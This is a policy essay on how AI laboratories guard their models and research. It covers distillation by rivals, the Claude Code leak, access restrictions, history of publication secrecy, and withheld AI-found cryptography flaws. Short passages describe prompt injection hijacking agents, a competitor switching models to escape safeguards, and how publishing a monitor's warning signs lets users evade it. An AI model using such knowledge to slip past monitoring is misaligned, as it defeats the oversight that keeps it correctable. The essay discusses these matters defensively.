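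The best public evidence on what distillation can do comes from DeepSeek's R1 paper, in which the company distilled its own model. It trained Qwen-32B, a medium-sized open model, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and only 47% for the same open model when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. Distillation produced this large gain with less than 1% of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, which an outsider would have to extract, and competition mathematics is a narrow test.

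Evidence is mixed on whether a model trained on another model's answers gains ability in subjects those answers don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but improved little on tasks outside the training answers. Anthropic now reports, without giving figures, that in its own research distilling a frontier model helped a student model reach dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Student models today start out much stronger and learn from reasoning as well as answers, which could explain the difference.

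The copies also don't seem to catch up completely. DeepSeek estimates that its V4 trails the best models by three to six months, Lawfare reports. Computing power is probably a tighter limit for some companies. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

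### The Claude Code leak

Products can also give away their own source code. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code and accidentally included a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct the program's roughly 500,000 lines of source code. Copies spread within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the update and said no customer data or passwords had leaked.

The leak showed competitors how Anthropic instructs the model, manages its memory during long tasks and decides which actions need the user's permission. It also revealed unannounced features, but did not include any model weights. Developers who read the code reported that it inserts decoy tools to spoil transcripts copied for distillation. Competitors who know about the decoys can filter them out, so this may have been one of the more damaging disclosures.

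The rest was probably worth less than its size suggests. OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own programming agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so a competitor could study two similar products for free. A program that runs on customers' computers is never very secret anyway, since a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it. A laboratory should keep its critical secrets on its own servers and have someone check the contents of each update before release.

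### What the defences cost honest customers

A limit on how many questions each account can ask is the simplest defence. A competitor that wants Q exchanges, with a limit of r per account per day and accounts that last d days before the company bans them, needs:

accounts = Q / (r × d)

The competitor would need 9,600 accounts to collect the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter if each account lasted 30 days and was limited to 100 exchanges a day. Cutting the limit to 10 a day would raise that to 96,000 accounts, but it would make the product almost useless for a programmer. Banning accounts after three days instead of 30 would also raise the number to 96,000, without affecting honest customers, provided the company bans the right accounts.

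That is difficult when the traffic is spread across many accounts. The campaign in the letter averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, well within what an ordinary customer might send. Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar prompts.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are if it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. Some honest people will not want to show a passport to use a chatbot. The checks are also less useful against competitors who use a real customer's stolen login. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

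Hiding a model's reasoning reduces what a competitor can learn from each answer. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and Gemini usually does too. But a summary makes it harder for customers to tell where a wrong answer came from.

The joint advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, MeriTalk reports. This could ruin a stolen dataset without alerting the people collecting it, but it could also harm customers who are wrongly suspected. If a company has 10 million honest accounts and wrongly suspects 0.5% of them, 50,000 customers will get deliberately worse answers without knowing it. Some might be using those answers to write medical software. Blocking an account is usually fairer, because the customer can at least complain.

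Defences at one company can also push copiers towards another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities after the model's safeguards obstructed it, then switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The models of a thief who chooses between targets predict this shift, and it is a good reason for laboratories to share what they know about suspicious accounts.

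### When a product belongs in the protected core

Most commercial products don't belong in the protected core. A model belongs there if nothing comparable is already available and either customers could cause serious harm with it or its answers would save a rival a lot of work. The laboratory can then offer it only to selected customers, or delay selling it.

Anthropic has not made Claude Mythos available to the general public. By September 2026 it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, and all the campaigns it described were against models on general sale. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attempts Anthropic noticed.

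Restricting access to a model does not rule out leaks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Mythos. If 50 selected companies each let 100 employees use a model, 5,000 people outside the laboratory can reach it. The laboratory should therefore require those companies to protect their accounts and saved answers about as well as it protects its own. US defence programmes that share a technology must likewise protect it to an equivalent level.

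The case for restricting access is stronger when a filter can't separate good uses from bad. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or weapons. It concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, because well-meaning and malicious researchers can ask the same technical question.

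The main harm from restricting access falls on honest people who aren't selected. A small hospital that can't use Mythos to find flaws in its own software may stay exposed, while a large bank with access fixes its systems. Restriction is easier to defend if it is short and the laboratory uses the time to help the most exposed organisations. It no longer protects anybody once anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

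## Which research should stay open?

A laboratory can lift the restrictions on a product once anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Deciding whether to publish research is harder, because the laboratory has to choose while nobody else has the result, and it can't take a published paper back. US officials have faced this choice since 1945. They gradually settled on guarding a few narrow areas closely and leaving the rest of science alone.

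### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official history of the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, sees in the history a "very delicate game" between openness and secrecy.

The report covered the physics of chain reactions, the basic ways of making fissile material and a few facts about how the bomb fitted together. According to Shapin's *Loose Talk* (2021), officials judged that everything in it was already known to scientists in the field, bound to come out soon, or not needed to build a bomb. The physics passed this test more easily than the chemistry and engineering, so the report included much less about those.

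The security editors had a more exact version of the second ground. They could release a finding if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could make the same finding in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Publishing also helped to protect what remained secret. In an account published by the IAEA, Smyth recalled that officials wanted a fairly extensive official disclosure because it would set a limit they could use to prevent further unofficial releases. People who wanted to release as much as possible and those who wanted to release as little as possible both supported the idea.

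The US government found it hard to decide what to publish about the atomic bomb project. The first printing of its 1945 Smyth Report mentioned that the reactors' own waste products had unexpectedly "poisoned" them and nearly stopped them from working. A later edition dropped the sentence, so a Soviet reader with both versions could see exactly which point worried the Americans.

The report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. No one can say how much the report helped, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had already given Moscow far more detailed design information. Many American scientists who had worked on the bomb learned from the report, for the first time, what had gone on outside their own speciality.

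In November 1945 the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked the chemist Richard Tolman to draft a policy for declassifying the rest. Tolman's committee, which included Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that hiding scientific information could contribute to national security for long, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*.

The 15-scientist test is still useful for AI, but it needs updating. AI agents can now do part of a research team's work, so a small group can rediscover more in a year than it could in 1945. But a small group can't easily get computing power. A clever change to a training formula would probably pass the test and could be published, while the results of a $100 million training run would fail it.

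### The Corson report

In January 1982 Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, warned American scientists that their openness was in tension with national security. His warning set off a wide debate, partly because the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had a panel study the issue, led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University.

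In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but reported a strong consensus that very little of it came from universities or openly published research. The panel also doubted that the Soviet military could benefit much from this research in the near term, and pointed out that openness gave Americans access to Soviet science.

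It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Passing it on would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other friendly country that has it controls it equally well.

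People often sum up this approach as building high walls around narrow areas. Suppose a government-funded university team finds a way to train models with half the computing power. The first condition clearly holds, since a company could use the method within weeks. The second and third probably hold if the rival has large data centres. The fourth holds only until somebody else finds the method. If a Chinese laboratory publishes something equivalent, the case for restricting the American version no longer holds, even though the method is as powerful as before.

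The panel recommended considering classification for government-funded work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. It also recognised a small grey area of work that met all four conditions but did not justify classification. It suggested that contracts for this work could require researchers to send a manuscript to the funding agency when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

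The finding that universities leaked very little is weaker evidence for keeping research open in AI than it was for the technology of 1982. A Soviet factory copying an American chip needed machines and manufacturing skills that no journal article could supply, whereas an AI paper can contain nearly everything a well-equipped rival needs. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and every leading laboratory has since built on it.

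The panel also had one main adversary in mind. A former official recalled, in remarks CSIS published after the September 2001 attacks, that the panel had noted that restrictions might have to differ for other adversaries but had not pursued the point. A terrorist group has no chip industry and may want very different knowledge from what a superpower wants.

### The rule of 1985 and its later reviews

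President Reagan turned the panel's approach into policy in September 1985 with NSDD-189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research, industrial development and product design. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible unless national security requires the government to control them, in which case it should classify them.

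This was meant to prevent a category of research that was neither secret nor open. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2003) likewise describes classification as the established federal method for limiting fundamental research, with other controls for advanced technology.

The White House confirmed in November 2001 that NSDD-189 remained in effect, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2010. In a 2019 review for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended reaffirming the directive. It also discouraged new categories between open and classified research, and proposed treating undisclosed foreign ties mainly as a matter of research integrity.

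In a second report in 2024, JASON accepted that some unclassified projects are sensitive. It advised the NSF to judge them case by case as topics emerge, instead of restricting whole fields, and to be cautious about limiting access or publication. No president had publicly revoked NSDD-189 by then, but it is a statement of policy, so a president could replace it without asking Congress.

NSDD-189 covers a much smaller share of AI research than it did of physics and engineering research in the 1980s, because it applies to federally funded work and companies pay for most leading AI research. Its definition of fundamental research also depends on what researchers ordinarily publish. If the leading laboratories stop publishing their training methods, research on those methods starts to look proprietary, and a university team that publishes a similar method may find it harder to argue that its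 work is fundamental research.

### What secrecy costs

The best historical evidence on the harm done by secrecy comes from American patents. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders required inventors to keep their inventions secret, as did orders under the later law of 1951. The government lifted nearly all the wartime orders together at the end of the war.

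Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared inventions that had been under these orders with others from the same period and similar fields, and traced how much later inventors built on each group. The orders reduced follow-on invention and held back commercial use. Companies that received them also shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders ended. But the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government wanted.

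The comparison is imperfect because officials chose which inventions to hide. They probably chose important ones, which later inventors would otherwise have used more than average. If so, the comparison understates the harm from secrecy. But some hidden inventions may have had few civilian uses, and later inventors wouldn't have built on them much anyway.

Two studies of more recent periods support the same conclusion. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) examines libraries that gave the public access to patent documents before the internet did. After one opened, local patenting rose by 8% to 20% compared with similar regions. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) examines human genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and kept behind restrictive contracts for up to two years. Later research and product development on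 those genes was 20% to 30% lower than on comparable genes, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

Celera is probably a closer match for an AI laboratory than a wartime radar engineer is, because a private company chose the restrictions and they didn't last long. But the gene studies don't fully apply to AI either, because Celera's restrictions discouraged others from working on particular genes that a public project was about to release, whereas a rival AI laboratory is free to look for the same training method. Rivals have often found AI methods within a year, so hiding a method may delay follow-on work by months instead of preventing it. The rival still uses computing power to rediscover the method.

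Secrecy would also harm science more in some kinds of AI research than in others. Hiding the details of a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars does relatively little harm, because outsiders can do little with them. Hiding a new test for dangerous behaviour, or a mathematical result that needs no special equipment, does more harm because many outsiders could use it.

Secrecy inside a programme can also slow its research. Groves wanted each Manhattan Project scientist to know only what their own task required. Oppenheimer told him that the scientists had to talk freely across specialities if he wanted progress, and Groves gave way. The leaders of the research divisions at Los Alamos then met regularly to share problems and suggestions. They talked openly within a very closed group, roughly as an AI laboratory's researchers could if it put a whole research team in one compartment.

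Administration is a smaller cost, but not a trivial one. By Shapin's account, the classification system cost American taxpayers almost $17 billion in 2016.

### Openness and the race between laboratories

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argued that openness looks mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people can use and improve each advance. Companies can also gain, because good researchers like to publish and taking part in the exchange of research makes it easier to understand other people's work.

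Bostrom's longer-term worry was that if laboratories share their source code, methods and perhaps their capabilities, they will be closer together when very advanced AI arrives. A leader with a two-year advantage can spend six months on safety and stay ahead, but a leader with a two-month advantage would fall behind. Openness could therefore make it impossible to win the race while using any safety method that takes time. Closing research is also dangerous, because it could leave one company or government with far more power than everyone else.

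The race has tightened even though the leading American companies publish less. The best Chinese models are about 90 days behind by some estimates, and Anthropic cites fear of less careful competitors as its reason for not promising to pause alone. Bostrom feared a tight race like this one, and it came about without full openness. It might have come sooner if the laboratories had published everything, but the small gap suggests that keeping papers private is not enough to create a comfortable lead.

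Bostrom made exceptions for openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals, which seemed good in both the short and long term.

### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a result prevents more misuse than it causes. A paper helps an attacker only if they can use it and would not have learned the same thing elsewhere. It helps defenders only if it helps them find a remedy that works and that they can get to everyone who needs it.

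Publishing a software flaw often does more good than harm, because once a researcher reports it, the company that wrote the program can fix it and send an update to millions of machines. Security specialists therefore tend to think that hiding flaws mostly protects lazy companies. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed this view without checking whether it fits their own field.

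Publishing research often doesn't help defenders more than attackers. Suppose a paper describes how to imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech. No software update can make people better at recognising a fake call. Banks can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but that takes time, and families may never change their habits. By contrast, a paper showing that hidden instructions on a web page can hijack an AI agent helps developers more than attackers, provided the developers can change the agent quickly.

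This framework doesn't produce a number, and people can disagree about every part of it. It also covers only misuse, not the commercial or military lead a country might lose by publishing. A planner who cares about both would have to weigh them separately.

### What the leading laboratories publish now

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing but make sharing safety research more important. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company left out the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic said that year that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

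Google DeepMind, which had a stronger academic tradition, has moved in the same direction. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Six months is a fairly sensible length if rivals catch up within a year, because the company gets most of the benefit of secrecy and other scientists eventually get to read the paper. But some researchers also told the newspaper that they had difficulty publishing results that made Google's products look bad, and security doesn't justify withholding those.

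The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which academics at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed particularly little about their training data and computing power. The drop probably exaggerates the trend, because part of it comes from changes in the questions and the companies covered.

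The pattern continued in 2026, when OpenAI published a record of its models' progress but not the methods behind it. Chinese companies have been more willing to publish methods, as DeepSeek did with R1. So an American laboratory that withholds a technique can't assume that nobody else will publish it.

### Sharing safety research

A safety technique protects people only from the models that use it, which is a strong reason to share it. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is:

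1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%

If ten laboratories each carry an independent 2% risk of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 18.3%. If one laboratory finds a method that halves its own risk and keeps it private, the total falls only to 17.5%. If all ten adopt the method, it falls to 9.6%. These numbers are invented, but when several laboratories are at a similar stage, sharing a safety method will usually reduce the total risk more than perfecting one laboratory's safeguards.

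The laboratories do share some of this work. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models.

Safety research can be hard to separate from work that makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and later helped turn language models into popular products. A laboratory that published everything it called safety research could give away commercially valuable methods, but if it withheld anything with a commercial use, it would publish very little.

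Some details also help attackers get round a safeguard. If a laboratory publishes the exact list of warning signs its monitoring system detects, a malicious customer can avoid them. The laboratory can usually publish the general design and the test results while keeping the list private. Other laboratories can then build their own version, and outsiders can judge whether the approach works.

### Two cryptography findings in one week

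In late 2026 Anthropic published one set of discoveries about cryptography in full and withheld another. Both concerned public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely over the internet. Today's most common systems depend on problems, such as factoring large numbers, that a large enough quantum computer could solve, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" systems. Many of these use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because finding certain points in them seems to be very hard.

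On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One presented a new attack, and the others mostly supported the security of lattice systems. Anthropic had given the material to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. They published their verdict on the same day as the papers, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

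The attack needs a quantum computer and works on some lattices with extra structure, including the kind used in two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In theory it is a large advance, because the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than cryptographers had expected. As a simplified example, suppose an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes n^(log₂ n). At n = 256 both take 2^64 steps. At n = 1,024 the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^100.

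The real attack is much further from being practical. The group estimated that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks would be much faster, and even those are hopelessly slow. The group expected the new method to improve but advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum systems, because staying with the old ones would be riskier.

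The other discoveries came out gradually. On 2 December the NSA and two other US offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks that same day to speed up their move to post-quantum systems.

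On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish the methods, the names of the algorithms or the exact dates of discovery.

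| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Some post-quantum systems | Some systems in use now, but not the US post-quantum standards |
| Practical danger | None at present, since the attack is far too slow | No immediate threat, according to the companies and the government |
| Who saw the findings early | A group of outside cryptographers, two weeks before | The US government |
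| What the public got | Full papers | A warning and advice to upgrade |
| Who judged the danger | Anthropic and outside cryptographers, who published their reasoning | The companies and the US government |
| Can outsiders check the judgement? | Yes | No |

The difference in practical danger largely justifies the difference in treatment. Nobody could use the lattice attack to read a message, and cryptographers needed the details to improve the standards before someone could. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the undisclosed weaknesses have an effective remedy, but it spreads slowly. A company can't replace the cryptography in every bank, phone and hospital with one update. Anthropic and OpenAI did not expect to finish switching their own systems until the first half of 2027.

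### When withholding a method makes people safer

A short calculation shows when withholding helps. Let f be the number of months it takes to replace the weak systems if the method is public, d the extra delay if it stays secret, and r the number of months before an attacker finds it independently. If the discoverer publishes at once, attackers have f months in which to use the method. If the discoverer withholds it, they have:

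exposure = f + d − r

or no time at all if this is negative. Withholding is better whenever d is smaller than r, as long as there is any exposure to prevent.

| Time to replace (f) | Extra delay from secrecy (d) | Time until an attacker finds it (r) | Exposure if published | Exposure if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0 | 6 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 9 months | 6 months | 24 months | 27 months |
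| 6 months | 0 | 12 months | 6 months | None |

The calculation assumes that attackers can use a method as soon as they have it. The result also depends on whether someone already had the method. If a foreign intelligence service found the weaknesses years ago, r is zero, and any delay that secrecy causes does harm with no benefit.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues in effect that d is large. NIST, the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, issued only a short statement that named no algorithms, so people deciding what to upgrade first had to rely on rumours. Soghoian fears a rushed and expensive migration that could take important systems down. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government.

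The warning also gave attackers a clue. The NSA had to tell operators which kinds of encryption to remove, and within days the programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from its guidance that the discovery might be an attack on a widely used type of elliptic curve. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard much the same from a source. No official has confirmed either claim. If they are right, a rival now knows where to look, so r is shorter than it would have been under complete silence.

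Even so, the warning was probably worth it. Complete silence would have kept attackers uninformed for longer, but nobody would have upgraded faster. Geo News reports that Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption after the announcement.

### The reported pause

Withholding a method is different from not looking for one. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), the first story about the pauses that the NSA reportedly requested appeared in The Information and covered OpenAI's decision not to use its AI for code-breaking mathematics. Sources later told Reuters that Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November.

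DiMolfetta noted that the NSA has not said whether it made the request, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every laboratory had complied. Anthropic published the lattice papers during its reported pause, so the request may not have covered finished work, or may not have covered lattices.

The NSA has tried voluntary restraint with cryptographers before. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the agency's lawyer recommended that researchers send the NSA their papers before publication, but be free to ignore its advice. A pause goes further, because it stops the discovery as well. It is also the kind of informal category between classified and open research that NSDD-189 was supposed to avoid, although the directive doesn't protect privately funded work.

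The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field. But her distinction is a good one, because a laboratory has to find a weakness before it can warn anyone, and it can keep the finding secret while defenders prepare.

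VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work. If the laboratories' security is too weak to prevent this, it may be reasonable to pause the research until they have moved it to better-protected systems. An indefinite pause is much harder to justify, since foreign researchers won't pause.

### Questions to ask before publishing

A planner can put a few questions to each result, starting from the assumption that it will come out:

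1. **Could a small team find it within a year?** This is the 1945 test, with AI agents counted as part of the team. If the answer is yes, secrecy buys little time.
2. **Who could use it next month, and for what?** A method that needs 100,000 chips helps a few states and companies. One that runs on a laptop helps everybody, including criminals.
3. **Is there a remedy, and how long will it take to spread?** If there is a quick remedy, the laboratory should tell the people who can apply it and then publish. If the remedy is slow, it should warn people early and hold back the method.
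4. **Can part of it come out now?** The laboratory could publish a result without the recipe, or a safety test without its answer key.
5. **Who outside the laboratory has checked the decision?** Outside experts could see the lattice papers early because they had no product to sell or government to answer to. A laboratory can recruit a similar panel for secret findings, under a confidentiality agreement.
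6. **When will somebody look at the decision again?** A date six months ahead suits most AI methods. A rival's paper should trigger an earlier review.

Suppose a laboratory has discovered a better way to filter training data, a test that detects when a model is hiding its intentions, and a result showing that a popular training method fails at large scale. It should publish the test and withhold only the questions that a developer could use to train a model to pass it. It could delay publishing the filtering method for six months. The result about the failed training method is harder to decide on. No attacker could misuse it, and publishing it would save other researchers a lot of computing power, but it would also save the laboratory's closest rival an expensive mistake. If the rival is a less careful developer or a hostile state, the laboratory has a security reason to wait. If the rival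 is an ordinary competitor, the reason is commercial, and the laboratory should not present it as a security concern.

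## Is it better to defend a narrow core or the whole organisation?

Once a laboratory has decided which results to withhold, it has to decide how much of the organisation to secure. It could put almost all its effort into a protected core, the small set of information, systems and people that gets its strongest protection. Or it could raise security everywhere, including the sales office and the payroll system. Under the allocation model, a small budget seemed best concentrated on a few assets, but the model leaves out how staff respond to secrecy and mostly leaves out intruders who start somewhere unimportant and work inwards.

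### The case for a narrow core

A security team can properly investigate only so many alerts a day. If a laboratory closely guards 20 things, the team can learn what normal use of each one looks like. If it guards 2,000, the team will probably spend most of its time processing requests. A small core also limits the burden to the people who work inside it, so everyone else can share code and ideas freely.

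Supporters of a narrow core also think that people keep secrets better when they have fewer to keep. The best-known version of this argument comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the US government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart of the Supreme Court wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". He argued that careless and cynical people ignore such a system and others use it to protect or promote themselves.

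Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's bipartisan commission on government secrecy similarly argued in 1997 that the government would protect its important secrets better if it had fewer secrets. Officials had made nearly 400,000 Top Secret classification decisions in 1995, mostly by carrying over markings from earlier documents. The commission wanted classification to lapse after ten years unless an agency renewed it, but Congress never passed the commission's proposed law.

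Overclassification persisted. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of all classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 2001 attacks, thought that three quarters of the classified material he had read for it should not have been secret. Both figures are impressions rather than measurements. ISOO estimated that by 2017 the classification system was costing the government about $18.4 billion a year. Around four million people held security clearances by then.

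With that many people inside, a leak can come from almost anywhere. Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had already caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job.

All this is good evidence that the American system is too big. It is weaker evidence that people would take more care with a smaller one, which nobody seems to have tested on a large scale. Laboratory experiments offer some support. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings, and found that the visual response dropped sharply by the second viewing. Employees who see "confidential" on every page probably stop noticing it in much the same way.

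### Attackers who start at the edge

An attacker can start outside the core. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that RAND's experts thought even an amateur could use routes such as leaked passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, tricks played on staff and tampered open-source software. Most of these can begin in parts of a laboratory that no planner would rank among its most valuable.

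A rough calculation shows why this matters. Let d be the yearly chance that someone breaks into the core directly. Let m be the number of outer systems, q the chance that an intruder gets into any one of them, and h the chance that an intruder there finds a way into the core. If these are all independent, the chance of losing something from the core is:

chance = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − qh)^m

Suppose a laboratory has 200 outer systems, with d = 2%, q = 1% and h = 5%. The chance is then 11.3%, and most of it comes from the outer systems.

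| Change | Chance of a loss from the core |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Halve the chance of a direct break-in (d) | 10.4% |
| Halve the chance that an outer system leads to the core (h) | 6.8% |
| Halve the chance of a break-in at each outer system (q) | 6.8% |

The numbers are invented, but a laboratory could easily have a well-defended core and still face most of its risk through ordinary business software. It would then gain more from separating the core from that software than from strengthening the core itself.

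Attackers can also combine harmless pieces of information into something secret. In January 2018 analysts noticed that the fitness company Strava's public map of exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases in Afghanistan and Syria, though no single soldier's run gave much away. US rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification.

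A laboratory's pay records might show which junior researcher it most wants to keep, the calendars might show whom that researcher meets, and a travel booking might show when the researcher will be alone at a conference abroad. A thief with all three would know whom to approach, even without knowing anything about the training recipe.

This argument has no clear stopping point, because almost any fact could be part of a larger picture. Officials who took it to its conclusion would end up with the system Stewart and Moynihan complained about. A more practical test is to write down the few questions a rival would most like answered, then check which ordinary records, taken together, would let the rival answer them.

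A clear boundary can also help a spy by showing where the important work is. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were probably working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. An intruder in a laboratory's network could similarly identify important work from a folder that rejects ordinary logins, or from a team whose names have vanished from the staff directory. The laboratory can blur the boundary by keeping some dull material behind the same controls, but guarding that material takes some of the attention that a narrow core was supposed to save.

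The boundary of the core also goes out of date. In early 2018 OpenAI was best known for its work on video games and robots. That June, a paper with four authors introduced its first GPT model. A planner who had made a short list of the company's most valuable work that spring might well have left the GPT research off.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that organisations guarding algorithmic insights "might not be able to rely on protecting just a few crown jewels". They propose many compartments rather than equal protection for everything, so their finding counts against relying on a single core more than against having strongly protected areas.

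### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project combined both approaches. The army guarded the whole effort with fenced towns and censored mail, and also divided it into compartments. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thousands of workers operated machines for separating uranium without knowing what the machines were for.

Even so, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the project's official history records more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, investigators looked into several Protestant clergymen in the South who had mentioned the energy in uranium-235 in their sermons. They traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

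The investigators were thorough, and one agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* recounts that officials writing an internal history in 1944 wrongly believed these efforts had kept any substantial amount of information from foreign spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites an estimate that spies passed the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material.

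| Spy | Position | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist at Los Alamos | Plutonium bomb design, methods of separating uranium |
| Ted Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos, aged 19 when he volunteered to spy | Plutonium bomb design, methods of separating uranium |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Part of the bomb's triggering mechanism |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer at a contractor | Plant designs for Oak Ridge |
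| Alan Nunn May | British physicist working in Canada | Data on a Canadian reactor, 162 micrograms of uranium-235 |

The two most important spies were physicists inside the core. Compartmentalisation could not stop them from passing on what they needed to know for their own work, and the open discussion that helped Los Alamos make progress probably also helped Fuchs learn more. But a machinist and a contractor's engineer also gave the Soviet Union useful material, and a planner who ranked people by scientific importance might have overlooked both.

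Spies also seem to have been more common among core staff. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that less than 0.1% of all employees were spies, while Dean's rough figure for the 1,000 most important people was about 0.5%.

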